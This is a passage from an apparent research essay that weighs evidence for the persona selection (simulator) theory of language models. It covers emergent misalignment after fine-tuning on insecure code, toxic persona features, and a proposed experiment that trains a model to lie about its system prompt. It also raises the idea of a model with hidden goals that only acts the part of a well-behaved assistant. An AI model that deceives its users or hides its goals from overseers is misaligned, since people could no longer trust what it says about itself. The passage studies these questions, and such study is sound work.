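Costa and Vicente told each model to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character answered 30 questions about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the most extreme answers, 0 or 5, 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 48 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. The measure of consistency fell by 75 per cent on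 average after insecure code, but also by 60 per cent after secure code, so most of that loss came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the code being insecure.

They checked that the models hadn't simply become less capable. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't fall detectably, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without mistakes.

Another comparison is more direct evidence against the idea that training on insecure code simply changes a model's character. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they weren't told to play a character. Selecting one of those toxic characters can't explain this difference, although selecting another character might.

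The evidence from inside the model is weaker. Costa and Vicente measured the number of independent directions in which characters differ inside Qwen3. This number wouldn't change if every character became darker in the same way. In the last of the 94 layers, it was 10.5 per cent lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than before, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all the layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point. An informal study of smaller models found that the same measure rose after fine-tuning, even in harmless controls, so the result may depend on the model or the method.

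It would help to repeat the role-playing test on models fine-tuned on *requested* insecure code. If their characters become just as extreme and inconsistent while their ordinary answers stay harmless, then collapse isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment.

### Scoring the findings

Some proponents of simulator theory say that results like these strongly support it. The table below applies the earlier questions to four findings that they cite and one that they don't. In one of the four, not yet discussed here, researchers fine-tuned a model to answer questions about birds using names from a book published in 1838. The model then described the telegraph as a recent invention and said that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain this result by saying that someone who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

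| Finding | When reported | Does the core entail it? | Did anyone use it to state the theory? | What rivals say | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code leads to broad misalignment | February 2025 | No, only permits it | Not in 2022, but in 2026 | Stronger features or general damage could cause it | Weak support |
| Requesting the code prevents this | February 2025 | Nearly | Not in 2022, but in 2026 | The model would comply anyway, so training changes less | Strong against simple damage, weaker against other rivals |
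| A "toxic persona" feature controls the misalignment | June 2025 | Nearly, if characters have their own features | Not in 2022, but in 2026 | The feature works without a character | Some support, but little against feature accounts |
| Old bird names lead to nineteenth-century answers | December 2025 | No, since a modern historian might use them | Not in 2022, but in 2026 | Features for old-fashioned text would do the same | Strong against simple damage, weak against feature accounts |
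| Misaligned models play characters less consistently | May 2026 | No, only permits it | No | Persona-model collapse entails it | Favours collapse |

The findings support the 2022 theory more than they support the 2026 statement, because janus couldn't have used any of them to develop the theory. But the 2022 theory needs more auxiliary assumptions to entail them.

A result can fit a theory but hardly support it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that researchers can read emotions from the internal activity of base models as easily as from that of post-trained models, and calls this "precisely" what the persona selection model predicts. However, any account on which models learn from human writing would also lead us to expect base models to represent emotions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

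### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the only rival is that fine-tuning damages the model in a general way. All the numbers here are invented. Say that broad misalignment after insecure code had a probability of 0.8 on the persona selection model and 0.5 on the rival. The likelihood ratio is

0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.

If the two accounts were equally probable before, the persona selection model now has a probability of about 62 per cent. Say that the result with requested code had a probability of 0.8 on the persona selection model and 0.2 on the rival. Its ratio is

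0.8 / 0.2 = 4,

which would raise an even chance to 80 per cent. The control is the better evidence although both results fit the theory equally well, because the rival has more trouble with it.

Multiplying the two ratios to get 6.4 is correct only if the probabilities for the control already take the first finding into account. For each account, we need the probability of the control's result given that unrequested insecure code causes misalignment.

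The mistake gets worse with closely related findings. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment with insecure code and with eight kinds of bad advice. If each of the nine results had a ratio of 1.6, together they would favour the theory by

1.6⁹ ≈ 69 to 1.

But after seeing the effect with code, supporters of either account would expect it with bad medical advice too. Suppose each of the other eight results then has a probability of 0.95 on the persona selection model and 0.9 on the rival. The combined ratio is

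1.6 × (0.95/0.9)⁸ ≈ 2.5 to 1.

The eight further results show that the effect is robust, but they do little to explain it.

The strength of the evidence depends just as much on the rival explanation. One supporter counts the model's description of itself as playing a "bad boy" as at least ten bits of evidence, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1, but this figure uses random chance as the rival, and nobody holds that models produce such text at random. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens features for edgy or rebellious text. The model's reasoning may well then mention a bad boy whether or not it has selected a character, so the ratio could be 2 or less.

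The findings give good support to the idea that fine-tuning draws on things the model learned in pre-training, but less support to the idea that it draws on a character.

### Writing a test in advance

Researchers have also directly tested at least one consequence of the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues expect models to copy the AI characters in their training text, so they recommend adding stories about well-behaved AIs. They report that Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of AIs behaving badly to the pre-training data and got a worse-behaved assistant, while descriptions of good behaviour had the opposite effect. This fits the theory, but many people would expect training on more descriptions of bad behaviour to make a model behave worse even without the theory. A sharper test would train one model on stories about AI assistants behaving badly and another on stories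 about humans doing the same things. The persona selection model implies that the stories about AIs should do more harm, because the Assistant is an AI.

Developers often give an assistant hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and may want it to keep them secret. If a user asks what they are, the assistant could reply "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both replies protect the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues also predict that training an assistant to say "I don't know" in this situation will make it more willing to lie in general.

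To turn this into a proper test, researchers could fine-tune three copies of one model:

- The *denying* copy learns to say "I don't know" when users ask about its system prompt.
- The *refusing* copy learns to say "I can't say" to the same questions.
- The *ignorant* copy learns to say "I don't know" to questions that it really can't answer.

The ignorant copy is a control, like the one with requested code, because it learns the same words without the dishonesty. The researchers would then ask all three copies 1,000 questions on other subjects, chosen so that a lie would be convenient. They should preregister what would count as success, such as the denying copy lying at least 5 percentage points more often than each of the others.

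They should also write down how probable this outcome is on each account, preferably with supporters of each account supplying the figures. With invented figures, the plan might include this table:

| Account | Probability of the outcome | Ratio in favour of persona selection if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | 0.8 | – | – |
| Stronger features without a character | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
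| General damage | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 |

The table shows in advance that the experiment can do little to distinguish persona selection from feature accounts, since training a model to deny things might strengthen its features for deception. Researchers who want to compare the two should look for a different test.

The plan should list the auxiliary assumptions too, with a way to check each one:

- *The training worked.* The denying copy should also deny knowing system prompts that it never saw in training.
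- *The model has the information.* It should follow the hidden instructions correctly while denying that it knows them.
- *The denial is a sign of dishonesty.* An honest but discreet employee might also say "I don't know" to protect an employer's secret. Researchers could ask people beforehand what sort of person would give that answer.
- *The model is able to lie.* The original model should lie convincingly when a user asks it to play a liar.

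The last check keeps supporters from excusing failures by saying that the model lacks ability. Marks and colleagues suggest that when a model makes a mistake no ordinary person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, it is still trying to simulate a human-like character but lacks the ability to do it well. That may be true of arithmetic, but supporters could explain almost any failure in the same way, much as Wentworth's fallback prediction let biologists look for a hidden use for any wasteful reaction.

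If all four checks succeed and the denying copy lies no more than the others, the result counts against the core claim that training changes the Assistant to fit the character its replies suggest. If the denying and ignorant copies both lie more than the refusing copy, the cause is probably the wording of the replies rather than their dishonesty. A single failed prediction might still be due to an overlooked auxiliary assumption, but the same failure with several kinds of lie and several models would be hard to attribute to anything but the core claim.

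Supporters also need to say which version of the theory they are testing. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. They consider one view in which the model is a neutral engine that runs the character, and another in which the model has alien goals of its own and only acts the part. In an experiment they describe, a user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variations, its base model usually gave both results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. If the theory is compatible with every view of where goals come from, this result can't count against it. Supporters who think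 that all the goals belong to the Assistant should say which results in the coin experiment would prove them wrong.
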